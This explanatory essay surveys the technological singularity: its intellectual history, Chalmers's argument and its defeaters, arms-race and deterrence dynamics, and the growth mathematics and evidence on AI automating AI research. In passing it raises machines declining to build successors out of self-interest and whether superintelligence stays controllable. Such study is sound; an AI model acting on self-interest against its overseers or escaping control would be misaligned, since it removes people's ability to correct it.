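# What Could Bring About or Prevent a Technological Singularity, and the Role of an Arms Race

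## What a technological singularity is and what it would require

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change so fast that earlier models of human affairs stop working. Most people who take the idea seriously today expect such a point to come from artificial intelligence (AI). Each generation of AI systems would help build a better one, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. If the loop ran long enough, it would produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain.

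The case for expecting a singularity depends on a chain of conditions, which writers on the subject took about fifty years to spell out. Understanding what could bring a singularity about or prevent one requires knowing these conditions.

### Origins of the idea

The word "singularity" comes from a memorial essay for John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who developed game theory and worked on early electronic computers, and who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam gave the subject one sentence, which doesn't mention thinking machines and leaves open which of the two men chose the word. In mathematics,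 an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every complex number. The phrase would have suited two mathematicians who wanted an image for unpredictability, but it is unclear whether either of them meant it that precisely.

The idea of machines that improve machines developed separately. Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, thought in 1951 that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Irving John Good, a statistician who broke German codes alongside Turing during the Second World War, described how this could happen. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur.

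The most quoted version came six years later, in Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than humans can, those machines could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People who quote Good tend to omit that condition, as Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. They also omit his opening sentence, which made human survival depend on building the machine early.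 Good's longtime assistant told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, combined von Neumann's term with Good's mechanism. He defined the singularity as "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can imagine the results of different actions and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that could do this even faster would create a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. Vinge thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

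Vinge listed four possible routes to a singularity, not all of which depend on AI: computers that "wake up", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if a singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

### Three meanings of one word

By the 2000s, people were using "singularity" for several claims. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted these claims into schools and complained about writers who blended them together. This section distinguishes three senses of the term.

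Vinge uses "singularity" to mean a limit to prediction. A person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it would move. By the same reasoning, nobody can say what a superhuman mind would do. The strong form of this claim seems overstated, since a poor player who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will win.

Good's sense, the intelligence explosion, is the causal claim that improvements in intelligence lead to further improvements, so progress accelerates. In current discussion of AI, the term usually means an acceleration that fits years of advances into months or less, without implying that anything becomes infinite.

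In the strictest, mathematical sense, a singularity is a vertical asymptote, where a curve climbs without limit as it approaches a fixed date. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) imagines a machine that needs two years of its own working time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, and supposes that every successor can do the same. The first step takes two calendar years, the next takes one, then six months, then three, and the total never exceeds four years. After ten generations, the machines are 1,024 times as fast and about 2.6 times as intelligent as at the start, and only a day and a half of the four years is left. The infinitely many remaining generations would have to fit into that day and a half. This is physically impossible, as Chalmers says, but he adds that the process might still run to the physical limits, which probably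 lie far above the human brain.

These senses can conflict. A forecast that extends the historical trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, contradicts the claim that the future beyond that point is unpredictable. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, under which progress should outpace the old trend. Only the intelligence explosion describes a mechanism that people could promote or obstruct, and Chalmers treats it as the core meaning.

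### Chalmers's argument and its defeaters

Good's reasoning has a gap. A machine that can design a better machine might design one that is only slightly better, or might not do it at all. Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. He writes AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

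1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades more.

If all three premises are true, superintelligence will arrive within roughly a few centuries. This timetable is far more cautious than Vinge's. Chalmers qualifies every premise and the conclusion with "absent defeaters", meaning that each holds unless something prevents the builders, human or machine, from using their abilities.

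Chalmers gives two arguments that AI will arrive. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so deliberate engineers should be able to produce it faster. The evolutionary argument is weaker, because intelligence may have needed very unlikely luck, and only planets that had such luck would have anyone to observe the result. Chalmers accepted in a later reply to his critics that it deserves only a secondary role.

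The step to AI+ depends on whether people build AI with an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but people cannot easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. A perfect brain emulation would likewise be only as intelligent as the brain it copied. A learning algorithm is extendible because its makers can improve it and train it for longer.

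The argument depends most on the step to AI++. This step needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 percent more capable than its maker, 49 generations give a hundredfold gain. But if a 10 percent gain leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. The AI researcher Drew McDermott pressed this objection. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered that his definitions already require each step to be of some minimum size. That is logically correct, but it leaves open whether real systems would keep taking steps of that size. His positive evidence is thin. He says that small differences between people can matter enormously, since Turing's abilities led to the computer and an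 average person's led to nothing comparable. One such example cannot settle how hard the hundredth improvement would be.

Even an intelligence explosion might be narrow. A system could use its programming ability to keep improving that ability without getting better at science, waging war or making peace. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. He expects enough abilities to rise together for the result to be interesting, but he acknowledges that the question is open.

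Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems. He deliberately keeps the definition narrow. If it covered anything that prevents a singularity, his conclusion would be only that there will be a singularity unless something prevents it. Diminishing returns, for example, are not a defeater, because in that case the systems never had the capacity.

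Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war, a technological accident, or a shortage of energy or money. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of resources, though he expects energy to last for many generations of machines. Motivational defeaters are failures or conflicts of will. People might no longer want to build such systems, or governments might block them by legal, financial or military means. The machines might also decline to build successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they saw that a successor would not serve their interests. Good assumes without argument that each machine does whatever it can.

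Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacles to a singularity are motivational, but that it is far from obvious that anything will prevent one. His argument produced little agreement among people who had studied it. By his count, of the 26 commentaries on his paper, about four endorsed a singularity as likely, about eleven leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected it outright.

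### The conditions

Put together, the arguments of Good, Vinge and Chalmers imply that all of the following have to hold:

- Superhuman machine intelligence is possible, and people can find a way to build it.
- Each improvement makes the next one easier or faster, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems that remain.
- Money and physical inputs (chips, electricity, factories) last for as long as the process needs them.
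- No catastrophe interrupts it.
- Nobody who is able to stop it does so.

The physical inputs a singularity would require depend on which technologies AI helps improve. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion that better software alone could drive from one that also needs AI to improve chip technology, and from a "full-stack" explosion that needs AI to improve chip production as well. Developing new software takes far less time than building a chip factory, so a software explosion could start earliest and would need the least new construction.

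A singularity needs all of these conditions, so the failure of any one would block it, but only for as long as that failure lasts. A war that wrecked the world's chip factories would delay the process until somebody rebuilt them, and a ban would work only while everyone capable of breaking it complied. Chalmers doubts that active prevention could succeed indefinitely.

### Arms races and deterrence

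Rivalry between states most directly affects whether anyone would choose to stop developing advanced AI. Chalmers asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, whether the American government might try to prevent advanced AI because of the danger. They generally agreed that it would not, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to develop it first. Vinge made the same argument in 1993.

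People often call such a situation an arms race, but the term has a narrower meaning in the study of war. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which two or more nations raise their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. Military spending normally grows 4 to 5 percent a year, but in an arms race the growth exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 to 25. A budget doubles in about sixteen years at 4.5 percent growth and in under four years at 20 percent. The standard cases are the British and German navies before the First World War and the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, described the mechanism in a speech recorded in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). He said that if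 the United States built a heavy defence against missiles, the Soviet Union would build enough extra missiles to cancel it out, and both countries would have spent a fortune without becoming safer.

A technology race is a competition to develop and adopt something useful across a whole economy. Britain and Germany industrialised early and more than doubled their output per person between 1830 and 1890, while output per person in Russia, which lagged, grew by 7 percent. Greater wealth led to greater military power. Countries in a technology race can all end up richer, which is seldom true of an arms race, and AI is more like electricity than a battleship. The two kinds of race can still happen at the same time, because a hospital and an army may use the same AI system.

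Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening harm greater than the act's gain. McNamara (1967), in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech, explained how it works with nuclear weapons. If one country destroys all its enemy's missile silos and airfields in a surprise attack, any enemy submarines at sea survive and can destroy the attacker's cities. This ability to retaliate after an attack is called a second strike. In 1967 the United States had 41 missile submarines to provide it, most of them under water at any moment. When both sides have a second strike, starting a nuclear war is suicidal, a condition known as mutual assured destruction (MAD). Deterrence fails if one side acquires what McNamara called a first-strike capability, the power to eliminate the other's retaliatory forces before they can fire.

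Shulman and Armstrong connect this to Chalmers's motivational defeaters. They argue that during an intelligence explosion, a state only months behind could be many generations behind in weapons technology, and the leader might then be able to disarm even a nuclear-armed rival safely. A government that believed this would have a strong reason to continue research it knew to be dangerous.

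## The mathematics of runaway self-improvement

One condition for a singularity is that each improvement in AI makes the next one sufficiently easier or faster. Growth equations give the threshold for how much is sufficient. They also show that growth can keep speeding up forever without ever becoming infinite.

### Capability that feeds its own growth

Let A stand for the capability of AI systems on some numerical scale, and dA/dt for the speed at which it rises. If AI does the research that improves AI, this speed depends on A itself. The simplest useful equation is

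dA/dt = k·A^r

Here k is a positive constant that sets the pace, and r is the growth exponent. With r = 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of progress. With r = 2 it quadruples the speed, and with r = 1/2 it multiplies the speed by about 1.4.

The value of r determines how the doubling time of A changes as A grows. Each doubling adds twice as much to A as the one before, at 2^r times the speed, so it takes 2^(1−r) times as long. When r = 1, every doubling takes the same time and A grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. When r = 1/2, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, and A grows only as the square of time. When r = 0, A grows linearly, and when r is below 0, it grows more slowly still.

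When r is above 1, the doublings get shorter. At r = 2, each takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, and all the infinitely many doublings fit into two years. The curve is a hyperbola with a finite-time singularity, which means that it rises without limit before a fixed date. If A starts at 1, that date is

t* = 1/(k(r − 1))

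In this equation, growth is exponential when r = 1, and any r above 1 produces an asymptote. With k = 1 per year, the asymptote is one year away if r = 2 and a century away if r = 1.01.

### A test for any growth law

The speed of AI progress need not be proportional to a power of capability, A. Economists like powers because changing the exponent is enough to produce slow, exponential or explosive growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord let capability rise at a speed f(A), where f can be any function, to find out which results depend on using a power.

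A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the speed of the car. Adding up these times for every gain from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral converges to a finite number, A passes every finite level before the date t*, and if it diverges, A never becomes infinite. The test works only if f(A) is positive at every level above the start, because A would stay permanently at any level where progress stopped. For f(A) = k·A^r, the integral converges exactly when r is above 1, which agrees with the doublings.

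If A grows at the rate A log A instead, its proportional growth rate is log A, which rises past every fixed percentage, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which grows without limit as A does, so A remains finite at every date. The exact solution is A₀ raised to the power e^t. Starting from 2, with time in years, A is about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 million billion after four. The number of digits nearly triples every year. Squaring the logarithm restores the asymptote, and under A(log A)², A goes from 2 to infinity in less than a year and a half.

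Ord suggests that research could follow A log A if there were A automated researchers and each one's productivity were proportional to the logarithm of their number. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the singularity, preferred this form because it has no asymptote, and he doubted that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Ord thinks only a narrow range of conditions would produce it, however, since a small amount of duplicated work would reduce it to a slower form of growth.

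More important in practice, the integral runs over all levels of A, including levels nobody has reached. Faster growth in one range can make up for slower growth in another, so measurements from a limited period can't prove that an asymptote lies ahead or rule one out. Growth that many people would take for a hyperbola may have no asymptote. Suppose that a measure of AI capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If growth rates kept rising on that schedule, A would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would reach about 1,300 times its starting level after a year but would never have an asymptote.

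### Jones's equation and automated research

Where would an exponent above 1 come from? Most recent work starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

In Jones's model, A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant measuring how productive researchers are. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. If λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β, which is positive, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β = 0.4, each doubling of the level of technology lowers its growth rate by about 24 percent if the amount of research labour stays the same.

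With a fixed number of people, growth therefore slows. It stays steady only if the research workforce keeps expanding, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the steady rate as λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. If λ/β were one half, effort that grew by 4 percent a year would sustain technological growth of 2 percent. Research effort actually grew by an estimated 4.3 percent a year from 1930 to 2015. λ and β are hard to measure separately because, when a growing workforce gets less done per person, either the researchers are duplicating each other's work or the ideas have become harder. Anyone who assumes more duplication has to lower the estimate of β to match.

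AI changes the equation by making research labour something that research can produce. Let A now measure the efficiency of AI systems, meaning how much research labour a given stock of computing hardware (compute) can supply. If AI does all the research, then L = C·A, where C is the amount of compute. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this reduces to the earlier equation dA/dt = k·A^r, with growth exponent r = 1 + λ − β. This exponent is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. Better AI then adds research labour faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find, so growth accelerates even without new chips.

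Ord points out that this describes an explosion in the quantity of research labour, since A counts how many researchers the chips can run, not how clever they are. Ord treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. This literature does not yet include a model of rising intelligence itself.

The letter r has different meanings in different papers. Ord uses it for the growth exponent, 1 + λ − β. Much of the literature, including *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), uses it for the returns ratio, λ/β, which that paper calls the "returns to research". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans.) Both quantities equal 1 when λ = β, but they can differ elsewhere. An exponent of 0 means growth is linear, while a ratio of 0 means that extra research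 labour achieves nothing.

Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4. The returns ratio is 1.5 and the growth exponent is 1.2. Let A start at 1, with a growth rate of 1 a year, a pace that would multiply A by 2.7 in a year if it stayed constant. It doesn't stay constant, because the growth rate equals A^0.2 and so rises with A. Solving the equation gives

A = (1 − t/5)^(−5), with a growth rate of 1/(1 − t/5)

The growth rate doubles in 2.5 years. It reaches ten times its initial value after 4.5 years, when A has reached 100,000, and approaches infinity at 5 years. Swapping the two values, so that λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, gives a ratio of about 0.67 and an exponent of 0.8. The growth rate is then 1/(1 + t/5), which halves in 5 years.

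| Years from start | A if λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | A if λ = β | A if λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 13 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 98 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 3,125 | 55 | 19 |
| 4.5 | 100,000 | 90 | 25 |
| 5 | no finite value | 148 | 32 |

After one year, the three cases are too close to distinguish with rough measurements. After four years, the explosive case is about 165 times as large as the slowing one.

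Researchers usually report the ratio because the exponent depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Technology has no natural unit, as Karthik Tadepalli notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Recording A² instead of A in the worked example would change the exponent from 1.2 to 1.1, but the ratio would still be 1.5 and the asymptote would still be at 5 years. The ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Above 1, a doubling of effort creates more than enough new AI labour for the next doubling. Published central estimates range from about 0.8 to 4, on both sides of this threshold.

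### Generation time

These equations treat improvement as continuous, as if AI got slightly better at every instant and used each gain immediately. Real AI systems improve in steps, because a person or an AI system has to design, train and deploy a successor before the successor can contribute anything. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and it changes the conclusion about asymptotes more than any choice of exponent does.

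If every generation takes six months, there are ten generations in five years. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite after five years. The same holds for any other date. A fixed generation time therefore rules out an asymptote no matter how large the improvements are, even if each system squares the capability of its predecessor.

Six-month steps make a large difference in the worked example. If A increases every six months by half of A^1.2, which is the gain the continuous equation would give if A grew at a constant speed during each step, it reaches only about 370 after five years, when the continuous version diverges. A still outgrows every exponential in the long run, but it no longer becomes infinite in a finite time.

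An asymptote returns only if the generations get shorter, and quickly. If they take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, infinitely many generations fit into a year. Chalmers's machines, which double in speed with every generation, follow this kind of schedule. So does an older model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AIs taking over the research behind Moore's law, the regular doubling of what computer chips can do. Each doubling of chip speed would double the speed of the AIs and so halve the wait for the next doubling.

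If generations shorten too slowly, only a finite number can fit into a finite time. For example, if the nth generation takes 6/n months, the first five take 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 months. The lengths shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. About 12,400 generations fit into five years and about 270 million into ten.

Ord proves that when progress comes in steps, there is an asymptote if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. A process whose generation times shrink as 1/n therefore has no asymptote, even if every generation multiplies A by 2^A. If the generation times shrink as 1/n^1.01 instead, there is an asymptote even when the nth generation adds only 1/n to A.

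Doubling time, the more familiar statistic, can hide this difference. If each generation took a year, capability might rise by a factor of 2 in the first year, then 4, then 16, then 256. The average doubling time would fall from 12 months to 6, then 3, then 1.5. Generation times that shrank this way would lead to an asymptote, but these doubling times do not, because the gains within each year arrive together and cannot speed up one another. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models.

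### What stops the curve

Nobody working on these models seems to expect a real AI system to become infinitely capable. The equation must stop describing the world by the date of the asymptote, and two kinds of limit could cause this.

One limit is a minimum generation time. Suppose no useful training run can be shorter than one month, so the schedule of 6, 3 and 1.5 months stops shrinking there. Four generations are complete after 11.5 months, and twelve more follow each year. If each generation makes A 10 percent larger, A roughly triples every year. If each doubles A, it grows about 4,000-fold a year. The second rate is extraordinary, but growth is exponential in both cases, so A no longer becomes infinite at a finite date.

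The minimum time for each round of improvement depends on the feedback loop involved. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model can take seconds, improving the way developers train models takes months, and replacing the lithography machines that print chips can take decades. The fastest loops also change the least. An agent that keeps rewriting its surrounding software while the underlying model stays the same will probably soon run out of improvements.

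The other limit is a ceiling on A. Data, algorithms, silicon chips and the energy available in the solar system each impose one, and Ord adds that even a perfect reasoner would need to do experiments. Growth slows near a ceiling, which makes the curve S-shaped. Ord combines the two limits to sketch an explosion that begins as exponential growth at the speed of human researchers, accelerates while automation shortens the generations, settles into a much faster exponential, and then levels off. The hyperbola would describe growth well only during the acceleration, although A could rise by many orders of magnitude in that time.

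Some measures could reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. The average time a system works before it makes a mistake becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes, even if its reliability has only risen from slightly below 100 percent to 100 percent. A widely used measure from the evaluation organisation METR, the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time, has the same problem. A system with an infinite result would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test but might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

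Recursive self-improvement could still be fast. If automation made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade.

### Are the growth assumptions justified?

The equations give the conditions for an explosion, but in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that anyone has given good reason to think AI will meet them. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. In the version of the hypothesis he attacks, that growth must be exponential or faster and must last until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than an average person. He thinks such growth is so unusual that it calls for far stronger evidence than the hypothesis's defenders have offered.

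Thorstad cites world population as a warning. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which population followed a hyperbola and became infinite by 2026. It is now 2026, and there are a little over eight billion people. The example is a good one, but the same history also shows that acceleration can last a very long time. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the past million years the growth rate of population rose roughly in proportion to its size, a hyperbolic pattern that held across a huge range before it failed.

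Defenders can also argue for a weaker version of the hypothesis. In *rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author distinguish it from the strong version, and argue that it is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety. Commenters on *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, similarly asked why the growth would have to last more than a few days. The size of the increase in capability matters more than how long the growth lasts, and hyperbolic growth produces most of its increase in very little time. But Thorstad is right that someone still has to show that the increase would be large.

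His objections to Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person are strong. The comparison covers only one moment, at the birth of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. It also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and yet could not have designed a computer. Ord's integral shows mathematically why such an example cannot be enough, since an asymptote depends on returns at every level and one observation gives the returns at only one level.

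The objection with the most data behind it is that ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies added more people and money. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI doesn't help, because the problems themselves get harder.

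An explosion can still happen even if all of that is true. β measures rising difficulty, and the equation gives accelerating growth whenever λ exceeds β. Thorstad's own semiconductor figures illustrate this. At one doubling every two years, 43 years of Moore's law doubled the number of transistors on a chip about 21 times, while effort rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings. The steady-growth formula then gives a returns ratio of roughly 5, far above the threshold, even though economists cite semiconductors as a prime case of ideas getting harder to find.

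The same figures bear on Thorstad's dispute with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* models the speed of AI progress as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom supposes that effort rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence and recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to it, so speed depends on roughly the square of intelligence. In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom inferred the falling recalcitrance from Moore's law, assuming that research effort had been about constant. Thorstad correctly replies that research effort had risen eighteen-fold. But if progress is measured by transistor counts and no work is duplicated, correcting this mistake lowers the exponent on intelligence only from 2 to about 1.8.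 Thorstad's conclusion that recalcitrance has been rising also requires that intelligence grow much more slowly than hardware does.

He argues for that premise too. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

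Whether progress is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. A chess player's Elo rating, for example, is the logarithm of their strength, where strength determines the odds of winning. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Ord shows that the test for an asymptote gives the same answer on both scales, because if a quantity grows without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm. Linear progress on a benchmark is therefore not, by itself, evidence against an explosion. Thorstad's demand that his opponents define what they mean by intelligence still applies, and the labour version of the model avoids it only by counting researchers.

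That count is also open to question, because the step L = C·A assumes that doubling efficiency doubles useful research labour. In the comments on *rebooting the singularity*, a critic objected that identical copies of one AI are no match for different researchers, who each bring their own ideas and training. The paper's co-author replied that copies can work on different tasks and learn different things, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to accept less and less talented people. The critic then granted that a few copies of a good researcher might raise output in proportion, but expected diminishing returns beyond that, because a company staffed entirely by copies would share blind spots and be prone to groupthink. If useful labour grew only as the square root of C·A, the exponent in the worked example would be 1 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.9, and there would be no explosion.

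Thorstad also doubts runaway self-improvement because of bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest cannot, the whole becomes at most ten times faster, so a single slow step can end an explosion. A tenfold speed-up would already be serious, since by Ord's reckoning it would mean a decade of progress every year. The calculation also assumes that the part that cannot speed up remains a tenth of the process.

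Tadepalli works out what happens if it shrinks. In this model research consists of many tasks that depend on one another, compute and the number of human researchers are both fixed, and AI takes over a growing share of the tasks without ever taking over all of them. Growth explodes if two ratios are both above 1:

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

When technology improves by 1 percent, AI becomes η percent more efficient and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ percent. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another. If efficiency alone improves fast enough, AI does more and more of the tasks it can already do, but the tasks that only humans can do still hold back research. If the range of tasks AI can do is all that grows fast enough, the same chips have to be spread over more and more work. When both improve fast enough,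 the tasks that only humans can do always limit research, but less and less. With σ = 1/2, each halving of the share of these tasks quadruples the research that a fixed human staff can support.

So an explosion does not require full automation, which answers the bottleneck objection for human labour. The model doesn't cover a shortage of compute for training and experiments. It is also continuous, so Ord's point about generation time applies to its asymptote. Real research that met both conditions would more likely show very fast growth without an asymptote.

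Thorstad's remaining argument is based on physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are about ten times as wide as an atom, they already produce more heat than engineers can easily remove, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Such limits certainly rule out infinite improvement, though no one claims it is possible. Whether they rule out an explosion depends on how far above present systems they lie, and the limits on transistors are little guide to how much better software could become. Thorstad suggests that algorithms may already be close to the best possible performance, but he doesn't measure how much they could still improve.

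## How far AI research already meets these conditions

A software-driven explosion needs a returns ratio above 1, research that can speed up without a matching increase in chips, and AI systems that can do most of the research. Published estimates of the returns ratio and the role of chips come from small, patchy data sets, mostly from before AI did much research. Evidence on how much research AI does is newer and more direct, but it comes from inside Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, which largely control what outsiders see.

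### A feedback loop with four frictions

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how a software explosion would work. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

In their mechanism, AI systems that get better and faster at research enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better systems, which enlarge it again.

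The AI research workforce could be very large. OpenAI has enough computers to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies employ thousands. The calculation assumes that AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's models. It also gives only the number of workers, but progress depends on what they could achieve with the chips and time available.

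Four frictions could limit any acceleration in AI research. Ideas get harder to find, and extra researchers duplicate one another's work. The compute needed for experiments or the data needed for training may run short. Some tasks may be hard to automate. Some steps take a long time however good the researchers are, especially training runs, which can last three months or more.

Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence on that last friction. If every new system needed a fresh three-month training run, Ord's result about generation time would rule out an asymptote. Developers might avoid this limit by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how much either would help.

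The evidence on data varies by field. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Recent gains in mathematics and coding, however, came largely from models learning from their own successful attempts at problems. This method suits AI research, where an agent can change some code and measure the result, better than biology, where results come more slowly and cost more. An explosion might therefore start in AI research and leave other subjects behind, which would be an example of Chalmers's correlation obstacle.

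The evidence on tasks that resist automation is theoretical. Models like Tadepalli's show that fast enough automation can overcome a bottleneck, but there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. One candidate is human code review, which became the constraint at Anthropic once its AI model Claude was writing most of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

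### Estimating the returns ratio

Chan and colleagues take their figures for diminishing returns from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), a post for the research group Epoch AI. Measuring the returns ratio requires knowing how fast research effort grew and how fast software improved. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language processing. They took existing estimates of how fast software had become more efficient in each field. Their central estimates of the ratio range from 1.2 to 1.9.

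All of these estimates are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. For language models, the 90 percent interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21. In the other two fields, the intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. Both include values below 1, so the data there are compatible with research that fizzles out.

Counting papers is also a poor way to measure effort. Modern language models use residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision research, which a count of language papers leaves out. The measure of output is no better, since Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate and had to assume that software improved steadily. Chan and colleagues raise the more serious problem that compute grew rapidly in the same years, and some software improvements help only on very large computers. An estimate that attributes all of the gain to researchers will therefore be too high for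 a world in which the number of chips stays fixed.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using data from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models about tripled each year. Since roughly two-thirds of research money went to compute, they gave compute two-thirds of the weight in their measure of effort. This gives a ratio of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

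That result is also sensitive to a single disputed input. Chan and colleagues use a newer estimate of training efficiency, in which it doubles every 4.5 months, or grows more than sixfold a year. Putting this estimate into the same formula raises the ratio to about 1.6, which changes the predicted outcome from a fizzle to an explosion.

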